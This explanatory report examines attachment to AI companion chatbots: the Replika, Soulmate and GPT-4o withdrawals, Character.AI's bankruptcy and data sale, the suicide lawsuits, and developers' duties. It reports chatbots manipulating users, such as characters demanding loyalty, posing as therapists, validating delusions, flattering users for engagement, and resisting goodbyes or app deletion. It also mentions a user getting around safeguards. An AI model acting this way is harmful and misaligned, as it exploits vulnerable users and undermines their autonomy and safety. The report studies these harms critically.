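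Users tend to give memory a larger role than the trials found, perhaps because many users were already fond of the chatbot that remembered them, while trial participants had just started using theirs.

### Benefits that users describe

Constant access can matter most to people who have few others to turn to. For *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) interviewed Vera, a 44-year-old woman whose husband works a lot and whose friends and family live in another country. She began using AI in 2023 for small tasks such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. She had not been looking for a romantic relationship with a chatbot, but by November 2025 she was in one with a customised version of Claude. She has an autoimmune disorder, and venting her frustrations to the chatbot helps. She says she would otherwise talk to herself or to the dogs.

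Rob, a software engineer, began his relationship with a chatbot while caring for two ill relatives. He had family and other support, but felt they were failing him. He told Tait he would "absolutely" have accepted if a good friend had offered to discuss his troubles over lunch. The companion seems to have filled a gap for both of them, at least at first, so social displacement is a less likely explanation of how the relationships began.

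Tait also sent questions to the two chatbots, and the article's boldest claims of benefit come from their replies, which describe Vera's improved self-esteem and Rob's new willingness to accept praise. These claims are weaker evidence because a language model can generate such statements whether or not they are true. Vera's and Rob's own accounts are more modest and more credible, but neither can know how they would have felt without the chatbot.

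Julian De Freitas, who has studied both the benefits of AI companions and their manipulative replies when users say goodbye, does not consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself. He told Boles that it can give people a sense of security and support that makes them more resilient, which is close to what attachment researchers mean by a secure base. But he thinks it also exposes users to emotional harm from the company's decisions.

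### Feeling needed by a chatbot

For *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2022), Linnea Laestadius and colleagues looked for harm in 582 posts related to mental health, written between 2017 and 2021 in a Reddit community for Replika users. Some users had become emotionally dependent on Replika in ways that resembled dependence on another person. Unlike people who depend on other kinds of technology, they felt that the chatbot had needs and emotions that they had to attend to.

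Users can start opening a companion app more often out of a sense of obligation, even when they don't need comfort. If a user came to believe that her companion was lonely on the days she skipped, she might start opening the app every day for its sake. Researchers who counted her sessions might then mistake the extra contact for a cause of the bond when it was a result.

Users who feel needed may also have a different kind of bond, closer to a mother's tie to her baby than to attachment in Ainsworth's sense. A user who mainly looks after a companion could still grieve deeply if they lost it.

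### Replika's update in February 2023

In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the change also affected adult subscribers in other countries. Boles reports that some of them experienced it as a romantic rejection. The next month, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

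In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues proposed that users were upset because the companion seemed to have lost its identity. On this account, a user who notices that the companion behaves differently concludes that it is no longer the same individual, mourns the original and values its replacement less. The researchers found this pattern in users' reactions to the update and supported it with experiments. They also found that companion users mourn the loss of a companion more than the loss of various other products.

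This is relevant to Ainsworth's requirement that nobody else can replace an attachment figure. Replika's users still had a chatbot with the same name and avatar and a record of their earlier conversations. If they regarded it as someone else, they were attached to something more specific than friendly replies.

Some of the anger was simply about losing a paid feature, which subscribers were entitled to complain about even if they felt nothing for the chatbot. Perceived loss of identity better explains the reactions of users who wrote about mourning than those of users who wanted a refund.

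### The closure of Soulmate

The companion app Soulmate shut down at the end of September 2023, and its users lost the chatbot and its stored history. Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of these users around the time of the closure for *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024). Their experiences varied, and some described the loss as a death.

Some users tried to recreate their companions on other services. A person who copies across a name, a personality and a shared history is trying to get a particular companion back, even if it runs on another company's software, and shows much more attachment to it than someone who picks a new character from a menu. Researchers who want to test whether companions are replaceable should therefore ask what people did after a closure and whether the new version satisfied them, as well as how sad they were.

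### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had been talking to. Boles writes that OpenAI had advertised the change in advance and that GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. After users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February, despite an online campaign to keep the model.

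OpenAI said in its January announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal because free users could not choose it. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of paying users (0.001 ÷ 0.05). But many of them may have preferred how the model wrote or handled their work, so the figure doesn't measure how many were attached to it.

After the withdrawal, the new model could draw on the same stored facts as the old one, but its manner was different. People who felt that their companion had gone were evidently missing something other than those facts. This is consistent with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a chatbot's warmth did much more than its memory to make people see it as a friend.

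It is less clear whether users missed warmth or flattery, and that trial could not separate the two either. A user who says GPT-4o understood her may mean that it was kind to her or that it agreed with her.

### Posts before and after the updates

De Freitas and colleagues examined both Replika's update and the arrival of GPT-5 in the study that Boles reports, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They classified 54,861 Reddit posts from Replika and ChatGPT communities by tone, main emotion, and mentions of loss and mental health, and compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after.

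| Share of posts | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative, after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Mentioning mental health, among those expressing attachment-related loss | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". The larger rise among Replika users fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But Replika's update was also more abrupt and removed a sexual feature, while OpenAI gave notice and soon brought the old model back for some users, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the strength of the bond.

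The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused the change in tone. It is harder to tell how many users became unhappier, because the share of negative posts can also rise when different people are posting. Suppose a community writes 1,000 posts in a normal month and 130 of them are negative. If the regulars carry on as before and newcomers add 403 complaints, 533 of 1,403 posts will be negative, or 38%. That matches the rise in the Replika community, even though no regular member's mood has changed.

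The mental health figures need similar care because the researchers searched for terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope", which are signs of distress but not a clinical assessment. One user may write that she is depressed because her companion has changed, while another may write that hers had helped her through an earlier depression. The second user has also lost something important, but the update did not cause her depression.

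### What distress at a loss shows about a bond

These interruptions are useful natural tests because users did not choose when they happened. In ordinary life, a person who is losing interest in a companion drifts away from it, so researchers seldom see what a sudden separation would do. The three cases also removed different things:

| Interruption | Companion's manner | Stored history | Access to the product |
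|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | Partly changed | Kept | Kept |
| Soulmate, 2023 | Lost | Lost, unless the user had saved it | Lost |
| GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026 | Changed | Kept | Kept |

People grieved in all three cases, including the two in which they could still reach a chatbot at any hour. To sustain a bond that has already formed, users seem to need the companion to keep behaving as it did before, in addition to access and stored facts.

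Users' distress at losing a companion is good evidence that it mattered to them. It is also evidence that the bond meets two parts of the definition of attachment: separation distress and, when a substitute fails to help, irreplaceability. It is only weak evidence that the companion served as a secure base or that daily contact created the bond.

Researchers could learn more from how long the distress lasts than from how intense it is on the first day. A person who has lost a habit or a favourite feature should adapt fairly quickly, while someone who has lost an attachment figure may search and grieve for months. The Reddit study followed communities for 30 days after each update, but different people may have posted in the first week and the fourth, so researchers cannot tell from it which users recovered and which just stopped posting.

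### Who writes about losing a companion

Forum posts over-represent attached users because people who don't miss a chatbot have little reason to write about it. Suppose a product has a million users and 1% of them are strongly attached. After an update, one in ten of the attached users posts about it, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. That produces 1,000 posts from attached users and 990 from everyone else. A reader who judged by the posts alone would conclude that about half of the users were strongly attached, rather than 1%.

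De Freitas accepts that the Reddit users in his study are probably more engaged than average and may have fewer friends offline. He expects them to react more extremely than most people, but suspects that the apps' design also contributes to those reactions.

Interviews with volunteers have the same problem. Skjuve and colleagues' first study included only people who had already made friends with Replika, so it could not show how many others had tried the app and lost interest. Rob moderates a Reddit forum about AI partners, so he may not be a typical user. The Soulmate survey depended on people willing to write about a loss as it was happening. Agnieszka Piotrowska, a psychologist interviewed by Tait, notes that data on who is drawn to these relationships and why is limited.

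The bias can also work in the other direction, because some users are ashamed of their relationship with a chatbot and may grieve without telling anyone. Users' accounts are therefore a poor guide to how common such bonds are, but they are still good evidence that the bonds exist and of what people feel they have lost. Surveying a random sample of a product's users before an announced change and again several months later would give a better estimate. Companies are best placed to do this because they know who their users are and when the change will come.

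### The bankruptcy and sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's users recently learned that they might lose their companions altogether. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after legal and regulatory trouble that included lawsuits over harm to minors. It told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform was still running but would close if nobody made a suitable offer to continue it. The post linked to support resources and explained how to export data or delete an account. Users who exported their data would keep a record of the relationship, but they could no longer talk to the character if the platform closed.

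Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they would want from any buyer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), their conditions for user data included:

- a chance for all users to delete their data before any sale
- a ban on using chats to train models beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to
- a privacy programme
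- advertising opt-outs that work across a person's devices

They also asked for safety measures, such as stronger age checks and the removal of characters posing as doctors or therapists. The states argued that removing names would not always make the chats anonymous, because a long history can reveal someone's job, living arrangements and location.

The standard contract that Character.AI filed for bidders on 5 November included none of these conditions, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Nine days later, Character.AI chose a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, to open the bidding at $10 million. The judge later required Character.AI to name the bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child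 Data*.

By then 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale. The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The proposed terms would have let the buyer disregard Character.AI's privacy policies, refuse requests to delete data and resell the data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The coalition wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) reports that it also wanted to exclude models trained on that data, and points out that deleting a conversation does not necessarily remove its traces from a model. On 18 November, the US Trustee, which oversees bankruptcy cases, appointed Lucy Thomson as an independent ombudsman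 for consumer privacy.

On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the platform running, and existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and the associated data will not transfer.

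That exclusion addresses part of the states' objection, but it works only if the company knows which users are under 18. The states had argued that weak age checks between 2022 and 2025 probably led the company to record many minors as adults. For the minors it does identify, the exclusion protects their data but may also end their access to the characters they know, although the company had already stopped them from having open-ended chats in 2025.

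Adult users face a related conflict. Deleting their histories protects their privacy but erases the shared past, so keeping the companion they are used to means moving those histories to the new owner. Someone strongly attached may therefore accept terms she would refuse from any other company, which is a reason to settle those terms before the sale rather than leave them to individual choice.

As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale. It had moved the hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both transactions around the end of the month. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

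## Lawsuits and clinical reports of harm

Character.AI's bankruptcy followed lawsuits by families who blamed it for harm far worse than the loss of a companion. Lawsuits and psychiatric case reports can document one person's contact with a chatbot message by message, in much more detail than a survey. But they begin with a death or a breakdown, so they leave out everyone who used the same product unharmed. Lawsuits also mix allegations, company replies and court rulings, and a judge may rule on legal questions years before anyone decides what happened.

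### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. It was the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a summary by lawyers on her side.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out her allegations. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He grew withdrawn, spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit his school basketball team. He also paid $9.99 a month for a premium version with faster replies. A therapist who didn't know about the chatbot diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. According to WORLD's *Tragic case asks whether First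 Amendment covers AI*, his family learned only after his death how much he had used the chatbot and that he was romantically attached to a character.

These allegations do not show how many hours he spent on the app. His mother's *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) to a Senate subcommittee cites reports that users average more than two hours a day, but his own use may have been very different. His journal is better evidence of a bond. He wrote that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with, and that both of them became depressed when they were apart. The entries show separation distress and a belief that the chatbot needed him, which Laestadius and colleagues also found among Replika users.

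Garcia alleges that the characters encouraged the bond. One professed love for Sewell and asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest. Others engaged in sexual role-play or claimed to be licensed therapists. Many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. In February 2024, Sewell's parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to the character he loved, which urged him to come home to her. He died shortly afterwards. Garcia told the Senate that the chatbot never told him to seek help from a person when he confided suicidal thoughts, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult.

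In its motion to dismiss the case, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, that Character.AI was a service, not a product, and that it had no special relationship with Sewell that would give it a duty to protect him. The company also said it cared deeply about users' safety, in a statement quoted in an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center.

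In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death or whether he was addicted to it.

Conway's ruling on product liability matters most for companion design. American courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from its design, such as its lack of age checks or its programmed humanlike mannerisms, but not for those arising from ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction is hard to apply to attachment. A typing indicator that makes a chatbot look like a person is clearly a design choice, but a chatbot's plea for loyalty consists of words that the company's training and instructions may have made more likely.

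Conway also ruled that Garcia had alleged enough to support a duty of care. If Garcia's allegations were true, the company had released an app that created a foreseeable risk, and it could control that risk. Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The judge did not settle the free speech question as fully as either side wanted. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Speech expresses something, and she doubted that a person makes an expressive choice when a language model composes a reply. Tech Justice Law overstates the ruling in its summary by claiming she concluded that the output was not speech. The legal scholar Eric Goldman emphasises the qualifier "at this stage" in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*.

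A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled before trial with the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. According to Legal Newsline, Garcia's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center described a settlement in principle of all families' claims over injuries to minors.

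The settlement may have compensated the families, but it ended the best chance to test the evidence in public. Garcia told the Senate that the company had kept her son's final messages from her by calling them trade secrets, although her lawyers had reviewed them. Researchers have even less access to such records.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts and eventually exchanged up to 650 messages a day with it. They say it presented itself as understanding him better than his brother did, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress and gave him information that helped him end his life. If these allegations are true, a general assistant became his main safe haven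 within months.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

Both sides also rely on counts that show less than they seem to. Adam's parents say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, but this count does not distinguish encouragement from advice to call a crisis line. OpenAI's count of referrals does not show whether ChatGPT undermined that advice in later replies. A better test would be to read each conversation in order and see what followed each sign of danger.

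The parents' more important claim about safeguards is that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations or alert anyone. If that is right, the company could detect the danger, but its product did not respond adequately.

Shortly after the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Long conversations are therefore more likely to produce an unsafe reply, so heavy use could be dangerous even for someone who is not attached to the chatbot. An attached user might have more of these conversations, but so might someone who cannot sleep.

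### Later suits against OpenAI

The California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped Raine with about a dozen similar cases from San Francisco and Los Angeles so one judge could manage their common issues. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, so the cases were still at an early stage in late 2026 and could last for years.

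Attachment is more central to some of these cases than to others. In one of the best known, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A chatbot could do that to someone who felt no attachment to it. His mother's estate sued separately in state court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause his estate's case because the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide what role ChatGPT played in the deaths.

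Other claims are harder to assess because the user was already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a Californian's claim that ChatGPT deepened the delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI could attribute the harm to his bipolar disorder, but the disorder does not rule out that ChatGPT contributed. People who are already ill may be the most affected by a chatbot's replies.

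In October 2026 Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. On the same day eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had already sued it in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also argue that it used flattery and imitated human emotion to increase engagement and build dependency, which is the closest the state suits come to addressing attachment. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives this argument some support, since warmer chatbots increased separation distress, but it found no detectable average harm to mental health.

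### Claims against a bankrupt company

Character.AI told the bankruptcy court that "potential litigation related liabilities", high costs and dealings with regulators had contributed to its shortage of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Under US law, a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Governments can usually continue enforcement actions but cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy process.

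The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as it explains in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the buyer will generally not be responsible for injuries before the sale, and people with claims will have to seek payment from the proceeds. The two winning bids include $44.7 million in cash ($24.7 million and $20 million), while the company has more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are normally paid first, so a family with a new claim may recover only part of it. Any family still owed money under the January settlements could face the same problem.

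The bankruptcy does not normally protect other defendants. Someone who has not settled could still sue Google or the founders, but would have to show that those defendants were responsible for a product that another company operated.

### Psychiatric case reports

Case reports have an advantage over legal complaints because a clinician has examined the patient and has no side to argue. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been immersed in using it, had gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. The psychiatrists read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and assured her she was not crazy.

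Her delusions cleared up in hospital with antipsychotic medication but returned three months later, and she needed another short stay. Doctors who suspect that a drug causes a side effect look for this pattern, in which symptoms go away when the patient stops taking the drug and come back when she resumes it. But before she relapsed, the woman had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she was still using chatbots heavily, so the relapse cannot be attributed to any one of these. Her attachment also seems to have been mainly to her brother, and the chatbot mattered because it appeared to offer a way to reach him.

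Danish psychiatrists led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard have looked for such cases more systematically. They searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions. That is about one patient in 1,400, but the rate is unreliable. The records probably miss cases, because clinicians may not have asked about chatbots. Where the records do note heavy use, it may have been a symptom of an episode that had already begun, since a person in a manic episode may talk all night to anyone who answers, including a chatbot that is always available.

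### What a single case can establish

A well-documented case can show that a pathway to harm exists. If a transcript shows a chatbot telling a delusional patient that her belief is true, no large trial is needed to establish that the chatbot can do this. The transcript also records what the safeguards did, which is direct evidence of a product failure even if the user would have come to harm anyway.

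Showing that the chatbot caused the harm requires knowing what would have happened to the same person without it. A civil court has to answer that question for only one person, and it needs only to find it more likely than not that the product contributed. A jury might reasonably conclude that it did in Sewell's case, but the verdict would not show how often such harm occurs, because the court would not have heard about other users.

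Lawsuits are especially hard to interpret when a product has many users. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had the same rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some would have used it heavily in their last weeks, perhaps because they were desperate. If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year, and a few dozen lawsuits could not show which had happened.

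Showing that attachment caused the harm is harder still. In Garcia's account, her son loved a character, the character asked for his loyalty, he withdrew from other people, and the product failed to respond safely to his suicidal thoughts. If the unsafe replies caused the harm, a company could prevent similar cases by handling crises better, without changing how attached users become. If the bond drew him away from people who could have helped, a crisis message might have come too late. Both explanations could be true, since a plea from a character he loved could have affected him more than the same words from a stranger.

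Researchers could learn more by comparing the same person at different times. With consent, or under strict legal safeguards, a company could link its usage records to hospital admissions for self-harm. Researchers could then check whether admissions were more common after a person's weeks of unusually heavy use than after their other weeks. This would account for lasting differences between people, such as a long history of depression, but a breakup could still increase both use and risk, so researchers would also need to examine what the chatbot said.

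### Users who credit a companion with stopping a suicide

Some users credit a companion with keeping them alive. In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. A direct question might have drawn more such reports. The finding fits the idea of a safe haven, because the chatbot was available when they were in danger and they felt able to confide in it.

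These accounts have the same weakness as the lawsuits, because none of the 30 students can know what they would have done without Replika. Many people who consider suicide never attempt it, and some of these students might have called a friend or waited for the feeling to pass. The survey also had no comparison group and left out anyone who had stopped using Replika within a month.

A survey of current users also cannot include anyone who died. Suppose a companion prevents 30 suicides and contributes to 30 others. The survey could find all 30 people it helped and none of those it harmed, while the courts would hear only from the families of the dead. Comparing the two sets of cases would not show whether the companion prevents more suicides than it contributes to, because nobody knows what share of either group is reported.

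Maples and colleagues collected their data from adult students in late 2021, when Replika combined an early language model with scripted dialogue, some of it based on therapeutic techniques. The students' experience is poor evidence of how a romantic character on a different app would affect a 14-year-old, but it is a good reason to find out what users in crisis would lose before restricting their access.

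## What developers owe to attached users

Some users seem to rely on companions in a crisis, such as the students who credited Replika with keeping them alive, and a company that discourages attachment could take that support away. But encouraging attachment may exploit users. Evidence about users can help a company choose between these risks, but the choice also depends on how far it should defer to what users say they want, and on what responsibilities it takes on when it designs a product for people to become fond of.

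### Adults who choose a companion

The argument for leaving adults alone is that people may give their evenings to a hobby, a religion or an unsuitable partner without justifying it to anyone, and a relationship with a chatbot seldom harms a third party. Telling a user that her relationship isn't real, or rationing it for her own good, treats her as unable to run her own life. Some users know exactly what they are choosing. *The Code That Binds Us*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, quotes a Replika user who prefers a robot because people come with "baggage, attitude, ego". That user likes the chatbot because it differs from a human partner, so the difference is not an objection to the relationship.

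This argument assumes that the preference is the user's own. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned a warm chatbot by chance came to want more AI companionship, so the product helped create the preference used to justify it. That doesn't prove the preference isn't the user's own, because friends and novels also change what people want, and few people think those preferences are fake.

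The argument against paternalism defends users' choices rather than companies' methods, so it gives companies only limited protection. It is a serious objection to a daily limit, which stops users from doing something they want to do, but a weak one to a rule against chatbots that beg users to stay, because users can still talk all night.

### Profiting from a bond

On the opposing view, a company that sets out to create a bond with a user owes her some care once she has formed it. The company can foresee that some users will become attached. Replika's chief executive has said of a companion that is always there and never criticises, "how can you not fall in love with that?" The company also chooses the companion's personality and memory, earns money when the user stays, and can change or close the companion whenever it likes.

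Developers can change a companion after a user has come to love it, and they receive the user's private thoughts. Novelists and musicians also profit from devotion but do neither, which suggests that developers owe their users more than artists owe their fans. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) calls relationships between users and AI "layered" because the provider shapes what passes between them. It also holds that the right norms depend partly on the AI's role, such as tutor, therapist or girlfriend. That is hard to apply to a general assistant, which may fill several of these roles in one evening.

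Manzini and colleagues add that the user has little power over the chatbot or the company behind it. A friend who manipulates her risks making her angry and losing her respect, but a chatbot has nothing to lose. The company could lose her business, though an attached user is the least likely to leave. Doctors and therapists have special duties because the people they serve are vulnerable. The researchers argue that the reasons for those duties plausibly apply to developers when people depend on a product for needs like companionship, though they do not claim that developers have the same duties.

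### A minimum for an appropriate relationship

Manzini and colleagues look for a minimum standard that any relationship with an AI should meet, and leave people to decide what they want beyond it. They draw this standard from four values that ethicists apply to human relationships.

*Benefit* means that the relationship's burdens should not consistently outweigh the good it does. *Flourishing* concerns whether the person can still grow, over the long run, into who she wants to be. *Autonomy* requires valid consent, so the person must be able to decide, free from coercion and adequately informed. *Care* means attending to the other person's needs, a responsibility that falls on the developer because the chatbot cannot feel concern.

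The woman with the jasmine might benefit from her relationship with the companion without flourishing. Each night's conversation comforts her, so she never confronts her manager. Her consent is also a problem, because she accepted the terms of service on the first evening, when she could not have known how she would feel about the companion six months later. Manzini and colleagues therefore want companies to seek consent again over time, but not so often that users stop reading the requests.

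The framework doesn't rank the values when they conflict. A companion that urged her to face the manager might help her flourish while ignoring what she had asked for. The researchers say an AI should support personal growth if the user wants it to, which gives priority to autonomy. They also accept that their values come from Western ethics and human relationships, and that some users want an AI because it is neither a friend nor a therapist.

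### Why users' approval can mislead

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that this work usually treats what people want as fixed before the AI arrives. In a long relationship, the AI influences both what the user wants and how she judges whether it is meeting those wants. They call alignment that takes this influence into account "socioaffective alignment".

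Reward hacking is a known problem in which an AI scores well in a way its designers did not intend. A cleaning robot, for example, might knock over vases so that it can clean up more mess. In *social* reward hacking, an AI uses social cues, such as flattery, to change what a user wants or perceives, and so gets longer conversations or better ratings while harming the user's wellbeing. Training on people's approval can produce this behavior without anyone intending it, so even a company with good intentions has a duty to test for effects it did not plan.

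Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts inside the user:

- between what she wants now and what would be good for her later
- between influence she would accept as her own and influence that bypasses her judgement
- between the value of the companion and her need for other people

They offer no formula for resolving these, but they suggest helping users notice patterns that users would not endorse on reflection. But an attached user's reflections may be a product of the attachment. Before a user starts, a company could ask her what kind of use she would be happy with, then ask again after three months and after a week's break. A consistent answer would deserve more weight than one given only once.

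### Ratings taken after several weeks

Developers usually train models on preferences that people express in single conversations. Kirk and colleagues conclude that these ratings overstate how much people will approve of a warm chatbot later, because its appeal fades over four weeks. Collecting ratings after several weeks would correct this, but might not change what a company releases. The warm versions were still more engaging in the twentieth session, so a company choosing on engagement would still have picked one.

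Worse, users can still approve of a chatbot after weeks of use while being less satisfied with other parts of their lives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Throughout, people found the sycophantic version more helpful and more understanding than the others, and they felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Yet they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), even though they did not spend less time with others. The researchers link the lower satisfaction to comparison,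 since these users felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew.

The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but it shows how a company that relied on approval alone could choose the version that leaves people less content with their friends. A better trial would also measure users' satisfaction with other people and how they cope without the chatbot.

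Such trials are slow. A company that ran one before every release would release each model a month later than a rival that didn't, and might be testing a model it was about to replace. It could instead run the trials regularly on current models and use the results to learn which quick tests predict later harm.

In its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI now criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). This is guidance for the model's conduct and does not commit OpenAI to choosing between models by how users fare after a month.

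### Limits on warmth

The case for limiting relationship-seeking behaviour is that warmth increased separation distress in the four-week trial without improving users' health. But banning only the most effusive chatbots would still allow the ones that cause the most attachment, because attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, not far above that of a typical 2025 model. A limit strict enough to reduce attachment would make chatbots less warm when many people like them as they are, and those users would lose the small lift in mood that a warm conversation gives.

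The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives no support for making a chatbot less warm only for vulnerable users, though it may have been too small to detect modest differences between groups. People who already used AI heavily reported 11 points more separation distress than those who rarely or never used it, but they did so whichever chatbot they had. The researchers also ran 104 tests of whether particular groups reacted more strongly to emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, and none found a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

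Developers could also let users choose, as OpenAI does by offering warmer and more professional tones. This respects users' autonomy but may not change much. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

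A narrower rule has better support. Manzini and colleagues say developers should not deliberately design an assistant to create emotional dependence, such as by having it say it missed the user. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, in *All Too Human?*, likewise accept that humanlike features are often harmless, and see the danger in users relying on an assistant so much that they lose privacy and autonomy. A companion can comfort a user without claiming to be lonely when she is away. Users who write fiction with a chatbot may want a needy character, and a company could allow that on request but not by default.

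OpenAI may have cut the wrong passages from its Spec. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, notes that the October 2026 version dropped those on kindness and loving humanity as part of its "style guidance", and objects that these were never matters of style. A company can remove displays of affection and still want its replies to be kind.

### Letting users leave and delete

Of the duties considered here, the duty never to obstruct a goodbye has the strongest evidence behind it and is the least burdensome for developers. De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people talking, and one of the apps they tested, Flourish, operated without them. Kirk and colleagues compare the tactic to an AI that resists being switched off, and cite a report that Replika chatbots had tried to talk users out of deleting the app. The duty should therefore cover cancelling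 and deleting as well as ending a chat.

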